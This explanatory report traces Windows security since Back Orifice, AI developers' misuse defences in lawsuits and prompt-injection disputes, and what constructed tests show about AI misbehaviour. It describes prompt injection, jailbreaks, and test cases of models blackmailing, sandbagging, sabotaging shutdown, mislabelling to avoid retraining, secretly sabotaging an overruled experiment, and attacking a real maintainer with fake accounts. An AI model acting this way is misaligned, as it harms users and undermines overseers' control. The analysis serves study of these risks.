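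Microsoft no longer makes the explicit commitment that its original announcement seemed to offer. The announcement said that separate profiles protected approved programs from malware, "thus making elevation a security boundary" (elevation is the step from limited to administrator rights). The current guide, Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), has nearly the same sentence without those words. The notes for an update, Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), describe the feature as "not classified as a formal security boundary". Microsoft may still fix breaches, because the hidden administrator is a separate user and Microsoft's criteria do protect users from one another. Mondoo's *Windows Administrator Protection Secure Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, a vulnerability database entry, gives one bypass a severity of 7.8 out of 10.

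The release has also been slow. Microsoft put the feature in an optional update in October 2025 but disabled it by 1 December because of an application compatibility problem. Microsoft began rolling it out again on 27 August 2026, and it is off by default, including in version 26H2. The MORSE team had said in January 2025 that it would eventually be on by default.

Even when on, Administrator protection would do little against a version of Back Orifice that stayed inside the user's own account, because such a program would not need administrator rights. Forshaw also expected malware to keep getting those rights by persuading people to accept the prompt.

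### The plan of February 2026

Microsoft came much closer to the hackers' request on 9 February 2026, when it announced *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent*. Windows would by default run only properly signed apps, services and drivers, although users and administrators could make exceptions. It would also ask users for permission, as a phone does, when an app tried to install other software or access sensitive resources such as files, the camera or the microphone. Users could later review their answers and withdraw them.

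Against Back Orifice, the prompts would matter more than the signatures. If a game asked to read someone's letters, the request would look suspicious, and the player could refuse it and keep the game. A request to see the user's pictures would look less suspicious if it came from a trojan inside a photo editor. The prompts would therefore give people a chance to stop a malicious program they had already decided to run, but they would not make such a program harmless, which is what the group had hoped for in 1998.

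Microsoft gave no dates in February and said it would start by showing people how apps behave. By early December it had delivered the driver changes and some controls for AI agents, but not the main changes for ordinary apps.

| Part of the February plan | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only properly signed drivers by default | Largely delivered: 26H2 drops default trust for an older class of signed drivers, after a trial period on each PC |
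| Only properly signed apps by default | Not delivered, and not among the first baseline criteria |
| Prompts before an app reaches files, camera or microphone | Absent from Microsoft's list of security changes in 26H2 |
| Prompts before an app installs other software | Absent from the same list |
| A way for developers to check that protections are active | In preview since 17 November |
| More visibility and limits for AI agents | Begun in August, with labels for agents' processes and containers for coding agents |

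The preview of 17 November is Windows baseline protection. Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) explains that Windows gives a single yes-or-no result for whether a PC meets eight requirements. The PC must have a security processor, start only trusted software when it boots, and isolate critical processes and protected memory. It must also block drivers that are unsigned, uncertified or known to be vulnerable, as well as debugging tools that could get around these protections. All eight already existed in Windows, and the preview adds a check of them together. Microsoft plans a general release in 2027.

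None of the eight criteria covers ordinary unsigned apps. Back Orifice installed no driver and did not interfere with Windows startup, so a modern equivalent could run on a PC that met all eight. Microsoft calls the list a minimum and says later versions will add criteria, so the rule on signed apps could still be added.

The containers for coding agents are the closest thing Microsoft has delivered this year to the 1998 proposal. They let Windows apply a policy that limits which files and network connections a program can use. Microsoft describes them as suited to coding agents and to code written by AI models. Nobody has fully checked how such software behaves, and the same is true of a game from a stranger.

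### Vindication, or an answer to later threats?

Microsoft's own explanations give the Cult of the Dead Cow a fair amount of support. MORSE's history of Windows, reposted on a forum as *Microsoft Evolving the Windows 11 User Model*, says that early Windows treated the machine, its main user and its administrator as the same. The group had complained about this in Windows 95 and 98, and Microsoft built UAC and then Administrator protection to separate them. Microsoft also changed how it views attacks that rely on tricking the user. In 1998 it treated the need for a trick as evidence that Windows had no problem. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) described fake error messages that persuade people to run a command as an attack in which "the user unknowingly carries the threat" into the operating system.

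But Microsoft did not attribute these changes to Back Orifice, and the threats it named came later. In February 2026 it cited the arrival of AI agents and complaints about apps that change settings and install extra software without consent. The trade magazine article *The Weakest Link* (ADMIN, 2025) links Administrator protection to Microsoft's 2024 figure of 39,000 incidents of abused administrator rights a day. The block on Outlook attachments followed a worm unrelated to the group behind Back Orifice.

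Some of the protections would also have been impractical in 1998. A reputation check needs a PC that is usually online and records of what millions of other people run, but home users then dialled in for an hour or so. Baseline protection relies on a security processor, which home PCs did not have.

The same excuse is weaker for separate privileges, since Microsoft was already selling them in NT. O'Reilly's *What Is a Nonprivileged User?*, a chapter from a programming guide, says that early Windows needed little security because it was not a networked, multi-user system. That is a reasonable defence of the early design but a poor one for Windows 98, which Microsoft sold to people who were going online. The chapter adds that programmers quickly learned to treat Windows as a single-user system where security "wasn't part of the picture". They then wrote the applications that assumed administrator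 rights, and Microsoft later cited those applications as its reason for moving slowly.

Compatibility was a real problem, as the withdrawal of Administrator protection in December 2025 confirms, but Microsoft had helped to create it, and each year of delay probably made it worse. The group was right about the weakness and roughly right about the remedy. There is much less evidence that its program made the remedy come sooner. Vista reached home users more than eight years after Back Orifice, and by then they had been through ILOVEYOU and many other worms.

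## When do AI developers blame misuse and not the product?

In 1998 Microsoft defended Windows by arguing that harm came from how someone used the product and not from a defect in it. AI developers now make similar arguments about their released products. Some blame the user who typed the request, and others blame an outsider who planted instructions for the product to read. These arguments are much stronger when the harm took skill and persistence to cause than when it followed from an ordinary request.

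### The New York Times and the manipulated prompts

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft. The newspaper accused OpenAI of copying millions of articles to train its models, and gave examples of ChatGPT reproducing passages almost word for word. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI responded in January 2024 by calling such reproduction a "rare bug" and suggesting that the Times had cherry-picked its examples from many attempts. In its own post, OpenAI wrote that the Times seemed to have "intentionally manipulated prompts", often by including long excerpts of the articles it wanted ChatGPT to reproduce.

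OpenAI thus admitted a defect and blamed misuse at the same time. The two claims are compatible, because a real bug may appear only under strange prompts. A month later, OpenAI made a harsher accusation in a motion, claiming that the Times had paid someone to hack its models, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024). The Decoder's *The New York Times allegedly paid someone to hack OpenAI's models* quotes the motion's claim that this person exploited the bug with "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use".

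Manipulated prompts can explain why a model copied text in a particular conversation, but not why it was able to. If someone pastes in the first half of an article and the model continues with the second, that second half did not come from the prompt. The prompts matter more to the question of harm, since few readers would go to this trouble to avoid paying for a subscription. The Times' lawyer, Ian Crosby, talked about training instead in his reply. He said OpenAI had conceded that it used the newspaper's work to build ChatGPT, and that the Times objected to that use.

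OpenAI has since supplied figures in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, which describes several searches for text copied from the Times and the other news publishers that have sued.

| Search | Size | Copying found |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim passages |
| Ordinary prompts about 710 articles | More than 68,000 answers | None |
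| Adversarial prompts by OpenAI's expert, 19 articles | More than 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Adversarial prompts by three publishers' experts | More than 250 million prompts | Parts of under 2.6% of their articles, and under 4.4% of the text of each on average |

OpenAI wrote that "no ordinary user would conceive of" the techniques its own expert used in the adversarial test. The figures support this, although they come from one party's brief and the publishers dispute much of the rest of it. They do not show that copying never happens in ordinary use. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each of them had one conversation a week, and the rate in the sample held, the number of verbatim passages would be

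1,000,000,000 × 24 / 20,000,000 = 1,200 a week.

The rate may also have been higher before OpenAI added a filter against such copying. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March a judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million records of output from before the filter. A low rate with the filter in place is a good sign for the product as sold, but weaker evidence about whether the Times was looking at a real fault in 2023.

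The argument about users has lost much of its legal importance. In April 2025, the court let the publishers proceed with a contributory infringement claim, which would have made OpenAI liable for its users' copying, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). The Supreme Court then set a demanding standard of intent for such claims in a case about the internet provider Cox. The blog post *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the Times dropped its claim against OpenAI in response. The claim ended without a ruling on whether the prompts were fair.

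Most of the remaining dispute concerns OpenAI's own conduct. The publishers' motion for partial summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, covers only training, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers also object to ChatGPT fetching current articles to answer questions. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their argument that this serves the same purpose as the original journalism. OpenAI cannot answer that objection by blaming prompts, because it built the feature to fetch articles.

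The judge had not ruled when Rijo (2026) reviewed the case on 2 November in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) had earlier mentioned a possible trial. OpenAI's page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, updated this autumn, still calls the newspaper's prompting "a clear misuse of our products that is not how people use ChatGPT".

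### Misuse as a defence in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had discussed suicide methods with him and helped him plan his death. In their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

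OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the causes the company proposed, which included "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Lawyers usually plead every defence that might apply, so this list is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI believed. But the company also argued specifically that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

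The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". This is a good reply to the point about the terms of use, because a company can forbid a use on paper and still sell a product that allows it, and few teenagers read the terms. Edelson's objection does not answer the point about earlier suicidal thoughts, which concerns what caused the death. A court would need the full conversations to judge that, and OpenAI filed them under seal. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the family had quoted selectively and that the rest of the conversations gave necessary context.

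"Unforeseeable" is the hardest word on OpenAI's list to defend. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse excuses a product's maker only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. The family says that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide. OpenAI's best evidence is that ChatGPT referred him to help at least 100 times, but this also suggests that OpenAI foresaw such use, since the chatbot could hardly have made those referrals unless OpenAI had prepared it for people in danger. The family also counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT. That count is less informative than it looks because it may include messages urging him to call a crisis line.

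After the family sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and get an alert if their child may be in distress. A later improvement like this makes it harder to argue that nothing in the product could have helped, although it doesn't prove that the earlier product was defective.

No court has decided whether the misuse defence succeeds. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge joined 13 suits, including Raine, at the end of January so that the parties could share evidence. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the families' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that the families were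 still arguing on 1 December over whether the law can hold the company responsible.

OpenAI has made a related defence in Florida, where a woman sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This defence may prove stronger than the one in Raine, depending on what the gunman told the chatbot.

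### Grok and the EU ban

Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Some of the people pictured were minors. Anyone could reply to a stranger's picture with a short request, and Grok would post the result publicly.

Musk first warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January he added that Grok produced images only at users' request, and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, which xAI would then fix. The people who made the requests deserve blame, but most of them got their pictures by asking in plain words rather than by hacking.

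The scale also counts against treating the images as rare abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has long been in conflict with Musk, examined a sample of Grok's output and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The group did not look at the requests, so it could not tell how many of the images showed real people who had not consented. Even one in a hundred would be 30,000 images. xAI also had some warning, because it had launched a "spicy" mode for sexual content in its image generator in 2025.

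X changed the product within two weeks. It first restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, which did not help the people in the pictures. Then, on the same day as Musk's remark about hacking, it said it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reuters reporters could still get some such images from Grok in February. The block was incomplete, but it showed that X could choose to refuse a whole category of request.

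The European Union responded by regulating the products themselves. A ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Legislators added it to the AI Act, the EU's main law on what companies may sell and deploy as AI, through an amendment that came into force in July. In Europe, a supplier can therefore no longer claim that only its customers did wrong. The ban is too new to show how regulators will treat a general chatbot that makes such images only when its safeguards fail.

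### Instructions hidden in e-mails and documents

In the cases about attackers, the user has usually done nothing unwise. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that the AI system reads, and the system follows it as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's e-mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward the others to a stranger. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the e-mail as one stream of text. Developers train models to give more weight to the first two, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in the model strictly enforces. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that, for this reason, developers may never remove the problem completely.

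A jailbreak differs from prompt injection because the user writes the prompt to make the model break its rules. Vendors often discuss the two together, although only prompt injection makes the assistant act against its user.

Microsoft's position on its Copilot assistants is the closest parallel to its 1998 bulletin. In January 2026 a security engineer, John Russell, said that the company had closed his reports of four problems. He had used prompt injection to make Copilot disclose its hidden instructions, bypassed a limit on the types of file it accepts, and run commands inside the isolated computer that Copilot uses for its work. Microsoft replied that the reports fell outside its published criteria. The possible reasons it gave included that an attack crossed no security boundary, affected only the environment of the user who made the request, or disclosed only information that was not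 sensitive.

This seems right for the commands. A user who can run commands only inside a space Microsoft set aside for them gains little. The limit on file types is harder to judge, because Microsoft presumably had a reason for it. The isolation in Copilot is a real restriction, unlike the user's rights that Microsoft cited for Back Orifice in 1998.

Microsoft does accept some prompt injections as vulnerabilities. In June 2025 it gave a CVE number to EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Labs had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee one e-mail, and Copilot might later leak company data without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. The company therefore considers what the injected text achieves instead of dismissing every report that involves prompt injection.

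Google's case for blaming misuse was less convincing. In September 2025 Viktor Markopoulos of the security firm FireTail reported that Gemini, Google's assistant, would follow instructions written in invisible characters, for example in a calendar invitation. Google declined to treat this as a security bug and called it social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people, but people cannot guard against text that the screen does not show. FireTail also found that several rival assistants removed the characters, which suggests that Google could have done so too.

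Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave an answer even closer to Microsoft's. In February 2026 the security company LayerX showed that a calendar entry could lead Claude's desktop program to run an attacker's code if the user had installed certain extensions and asked Claude in general terms to deal with the calendar. The extensions ran with all the user's permissions. Anthropic said the problem lay outside its threat model, the set of attacks it tries to defend against, because users choose which extensions to install and what to let them do. Users do make those choices, which gives them a reason to be careful. But someone who agreed to install a calendar extension and a tool for running commands probably did not agree to let a stranger use one to control the other.

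### What the bug bounties leave out

Companies pay outsiders for reports of security flaws through bug bounties, and the rules show which problems they want to hear about. Google opened a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025, with a top basic reward of $20,000. It covers attacks that make a Google product take harmful actions in someone's account or reveal private data. Jailbreaks, offensive answers and prompt injections with no further effect do not qualify, and Google asks people to report those through the product's feedback button. Microsoft's Copilot bounty has similarly excluded prompt injections that harm only the person who tries them.

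There are reasonable arguments for these exclusions. A jailbreak often works on some attempts and fails on others, and engineers can't fix it by changing one line of code. Google argued that it needs to study many such reports together and then retrain the model. Anyone can also produce weak jailbreaks in large numbers, so a company that paid for each one would soon spend most of its bounty money on them. Anthropic set a narrower test in 2025, when it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats its safeguards on a whole range of dangerous questions.

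Companies run into trouble when they use the scope of a bug bounty to judge whether a problem will hurt customers. A report can be out of scope and still describe something that will. Microsoft also overlooked this distinction in its 1998 bulletin on Back Orifice.

### Foreseeable misuse and determined attackers

The developers' best general argument is that a tool with a billion users cannot refuse every bad use without refusing many good ones. A question about poisons may come from a novelist or a worried parent. OpenAI's own figures on suicide show how hard the sorting is. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 95% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The share of its flags that are correct is then

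(0.95 × 0.0015) / (0.95 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.9985) ≈ 0.12, or about one in eight.

If every flag ended the conversation, seven people would be wrongly cut off for every one flagged correctly. This is a serious objection to blunt refusals, but a weaker one to offering help, which does little harm to a wrongly flagged user. The objection also gives OpenAI less support in Raine, where the family says the company's system flagged the same person hundreds of times, because repeated flags are much better evidence than one.

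The cases look quite different once they are sorted by what somebody had to do to cause the harm.

| Case | What it took | Could the developer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied Times articles | Long excerpts or large numbers of special prompts, with rare exceptions | Yes, and OpenAI was already working on it |
| Raine | Months of conversation by a teenager in distress | Yes, if the family's account of the flags is right |
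| Grok's images | One plain request | Yes |
| Commands in Copilot's isolated environment | Deliberate probing by a specialist | Yes, which is presumably why Microsoft isolated it |
| Hidden text read by Gemini | A planted message and an ordinary request by the victim | Yes, at the latest from FireTail's report |

The effort involved separates these cases better than foreseeability does, because a competent developer can foresee nearly all of them. xAI's argument is the weakest because a single sentence was enough. OpenAI's argument about the Times is fairly strong because its critics needed many attempts to recover a small amount of text. In prompt injection, the effort that matters is the victim's. An attacker may work for weeks on a message, but if the victim only has to ask for a summary, advice about careful use will not protect anyone.

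The effort an attack requires can also fall quickly. A jailbreak is text, so discovering one may take a month, but once it is shared, other people only need to copy it. Developers who dismiss an attack as something only an expert would try are therefore assuming that the expert will keep it private.

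## What does misbehaviour seen only in a constructed test show?

Companies and outside researchers also try to catch bad behaviour before customers encounter it. They write a scenario, place an AI model in it and record what the model does. If the model blackmails somebody in the test, its developer can answer that the researchers arranged the scenario to make that happen. Whether this answer is fair depends mostly on how much of the behaviour the setup supplied.

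### What each kind of setup can establish

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between capability (whether a model can do something) and propensity (how readily it tries to). The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and AISI says propensity is much harder to test. A model shows a capability by doing something once, but propensity depends on the situation, so a test measures it only for situations like the one the researchers built.

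| What the researchers give the model | What misbehaviour shows about capability | What it shows about propensity |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to misbehave | The model can do it | How readily it obeys such an order, but not whether it would act without one |
| A goal to pursue at all costs, and a harmful way to reach it | The model can find the harmful way and use it | Little, because the prompt tells it not to give up |
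| Pressure, such as a threat or a blocked task, but no instruction to misbehave | The same | Something about situations with that pressure, especially if the model had acceptable ways out |
| Instructions that conflict or leave a gap | The same | Little, until someone repeats the test with clear instructions |

Results from the first row are easy to dismiss, often rightly. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. The researchers concluded that governments should worry about models hiding their abilities. But models' tendency to follow instructions, which is not a cause for worry, explains the result just as well.

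An instruction does not spoil every test, however. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put models on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. He asked for help with the paperwork, including the removal of a line that recorded a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The instruction belongs in this test because dishonest founders do give such instructions, and the researchers wanted to know whether a model would refuse. (Models that researchers train to misbehave are another kind of evidence, since there the training supplies the behaviour.)

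### A goal "at all costs"

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published the best-known experiments in which a model is given a strong goal in December 2024. Apollo gave the model an aim, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then came across documents showing that its developers wanted something different. It also had a chance to pursue its aim anyway, for example by disabling the software that monitored it. Apollo called such covert behaviour "in-context scheming" and found it in five models: OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

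The experiments were good evidence of capability, since a model that cannot work out how to disable monitoring will not do it under any prompt. They were poor evidence of propensity because the prompt, as Summerfield and colleagues quote it, told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs", so a model that took an unethical route was arguably following instructions.

Apollo anticipated this objection and repeated tests without the strong wording. Scheming became rarer, but some models still did it occasionally when given only a plainly stated goal. Apollo also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems along with documents about how its score would be used. The model got 99% right when the documents favoured a high score, and 34% when they said that doing well would count against its deployment. It still underperformed when Apollo left the goal out of the prompt. This is probably the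 study's best evidence of propensity, although a model might also take such a document as a hint about the score its operators wanted.

All five models are now obsolete, so the exact rates matter less than how Apollo interpreted them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, wrote after publication that the group did not claim its scenarios were realistic or that models behaved this way in real use, but many people who repeated the results were less careful.

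### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which put models under pressure without telling them to succeed at all costs. In its main scenario, a model managed e-mail for a fictional company and read that an executive was about to shut it down. Other messages revealed that the executive was having an affair. This gave the model a reason and the means to blackmail the executive, though nobody suggested it.

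Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In the basic version, the model faced replacement and its assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction. When Anthropic removed the conflict and left only the threat of replacement, many models still blackmailed the executive.

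Summerfield and colleagues point to Anthropic's supplementary material, where the company admitted that the scenario behind these numbers ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Anthropic did not present the rates as a forecast. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it was "not aware of instances" of such behaviour in real deployments.

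Critics also objected publicly that the researchers had revised their prompts until blackmail appeared. A model that blackmails someone on the hundredth version of a story has still done so without being told to, just as an engineer who tries a thousand inputs before a program crashes has still found a crash. But nobody can treat the blackmail rate in that version as typical, because the researchers picked it for producing the behaviour. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that in their newer tests they were deliberately looking for interesting failures, and that their scenarios often include details tailored to the models they were refining them against. A model from another company might therefore score well only because nobody had searched as hard for its weak spots.

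A different experiment in the 2025 study suggests that such tests can also understate the problem. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being evaluated. This counts against the idea that the model was merely playing along with an obvious fiction, since it blackmailed less often when it called the situation a test. The result is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because Anthropic did not assign those statements at random, and something else in the model's reasoning may have produced both the statement and the choice.

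### Lessons from the ape language experiments

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield and colleagues, makes the fullest sceptical case. It compares research on scheming with attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers took this as evidence of real language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and counted what Nim did. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim mostly repeated signs until food arrived.

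The comparison leads to four criticisms of the AI research:

- **It relies on anecdotes.** OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model deceiving a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Later accounts seldom mentioned that a researcher had suggested the site and had done the browsing.
- **It often lacks proper controls.** Researchers compare a model with perfect behaviour, although random variation and ordinary mistakes would also make it fall short. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack was so wide that it could include a merely unexpected move.
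- **Its theory is weak.** Few papers state in advance what would distinguish scheming from following a confusing set of instructions.
- **It overinterprets its results.** A model can play many parts, and an actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not revealed a wish to be one.

Summerfield and colleagues illustrate the point about theory with desserts. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also says that another is better. If the model wavers between them, nobody is alarmed. But if the choice is between finishing a task and shutting down, people report the same wavering as resistance to being switched off.

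The sceptics argue only that the evidence up to mid-2025 could not support strong claims in either direction, not that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They are most persuasive about frequency, because a contrived story doesn't show how often anything similar will happen. The comparison with an actor is less reassuring. Unlike an actor playing a thief, a model with access to someone's e-mail can do real damage whatever part it is playing.

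### When the instructions were the problem

Researchers at Google DeepMind showed how to test the sceptics' explanation in a particular case. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Although Palisade had told the models to allow this, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, which many people took as a sign of self-preservation.

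Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of DeepMind noticed that the model had been told both to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down, but not which came first. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they added a sentence giving the shutdown priority, and the resistance disappeared. Gemini's written reasoning in the original version was also about completing the task, not about survival. DeepMind has an interest in showing that models are safe, but the experiment is simple enough for anyone to repeat, and ambiguous instructions explained the reported behaviour better than self-preservation did.

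Ambiguous instructions did not explain every later case. In a further paper that Palisade published in September 2025, several models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered with a shutdown even after explicit instructions not to. Ambiguity was the right diagnosis for the original report, but each new report needs its own check. This only requires stating the instruction clearly, running the test again and seeing whether the behaviour goes away.

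### Newer tests with better controls

One experiment by Lynch and colleagues comes close to what the sceptics had asked for. They gave models transcripts in which another AI model had refused an order on ethical grounds, and asked whether that other model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant". They varied one sentence, which explained how the label would be used.

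When the sentence said that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of its answers. When the researchers reversed the consequence, it did so in 3.3%. The transcripts and the right answer were the same both times, so the gap came from the expected consequence rather than ordinary error.

The same experiment also supports the point about unclear instructions. Some models had reasoned that an ethical refusal was a kind of compliance with a higher rule. After the researchers defined the labels more strictly, Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to give a usable label. Models from other companies made far fewer of these errors to begin with, but the comparison is not fair because the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve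 of.

Their most dramatic scenario had no such clean comparison. A model working as a research agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, but its colleagues overruled it and restricted where it could post. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of those runs it did so secretly, for example by replacing a file so that the experiment ran normally but had no effect. Among the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once.

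Twenty runs are too few to estimate the rates precisely. The researchers' method for calculating margins of error gives a range of about 34% to 74% for the true rate when the result is 11 out of 20, and up to 16% when it is 0 out of 20. Gemini wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion of a test made no clear difference here, unlike in the blackmail experiment.

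Lynch and colleagues call their cases early warning signs, not real-world incidents, and report that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. That progress is welcome, but it is less informative than progress on a new test would be, because a developer can train against a scenario it knows. It has also become harder to claim that nothing similar happens outside the laboratory. After a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

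### The AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI discovered that models in one of its own tests had acted against real people. The test was a cybersecurity exercise in which a model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had run it 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%.

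In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the change. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI (2026) found that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

A company that wanted to blame the setup could cite several facts. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking and had deliberately given the models internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's concession that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Mythos 5 had also called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters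 in the exercise. But AISI had named a target for the exercise, and no one had asked the models to attack anybody else.

### What the replays found

AISI then tested whether a misunderstanding explained the attack. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the testing software periodically replaces the record with a summary. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet connection.

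The added facts had no visible effect on what Mythos 5 did. With all 16 included, it continued the attack in every run, although the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. The facts did change the model's answers when, in separate runs, the researchers asked whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person. After about four additions, it said the attack was out of scope and harmful more often than it said the attack was acceptable.

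Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which they rightly find concerning. The direct order stopped the attack in the other 22 runs, whereas evidence that a real person would suffer had stopped none. Clear instructions therefore helped a great deal, as they had in DeepMind's shutdown experiment. The original behaviour was still not an innocent mistake, because a model should not need an order to leave a stranger alone once it has acknowledged the harm in its own answers.

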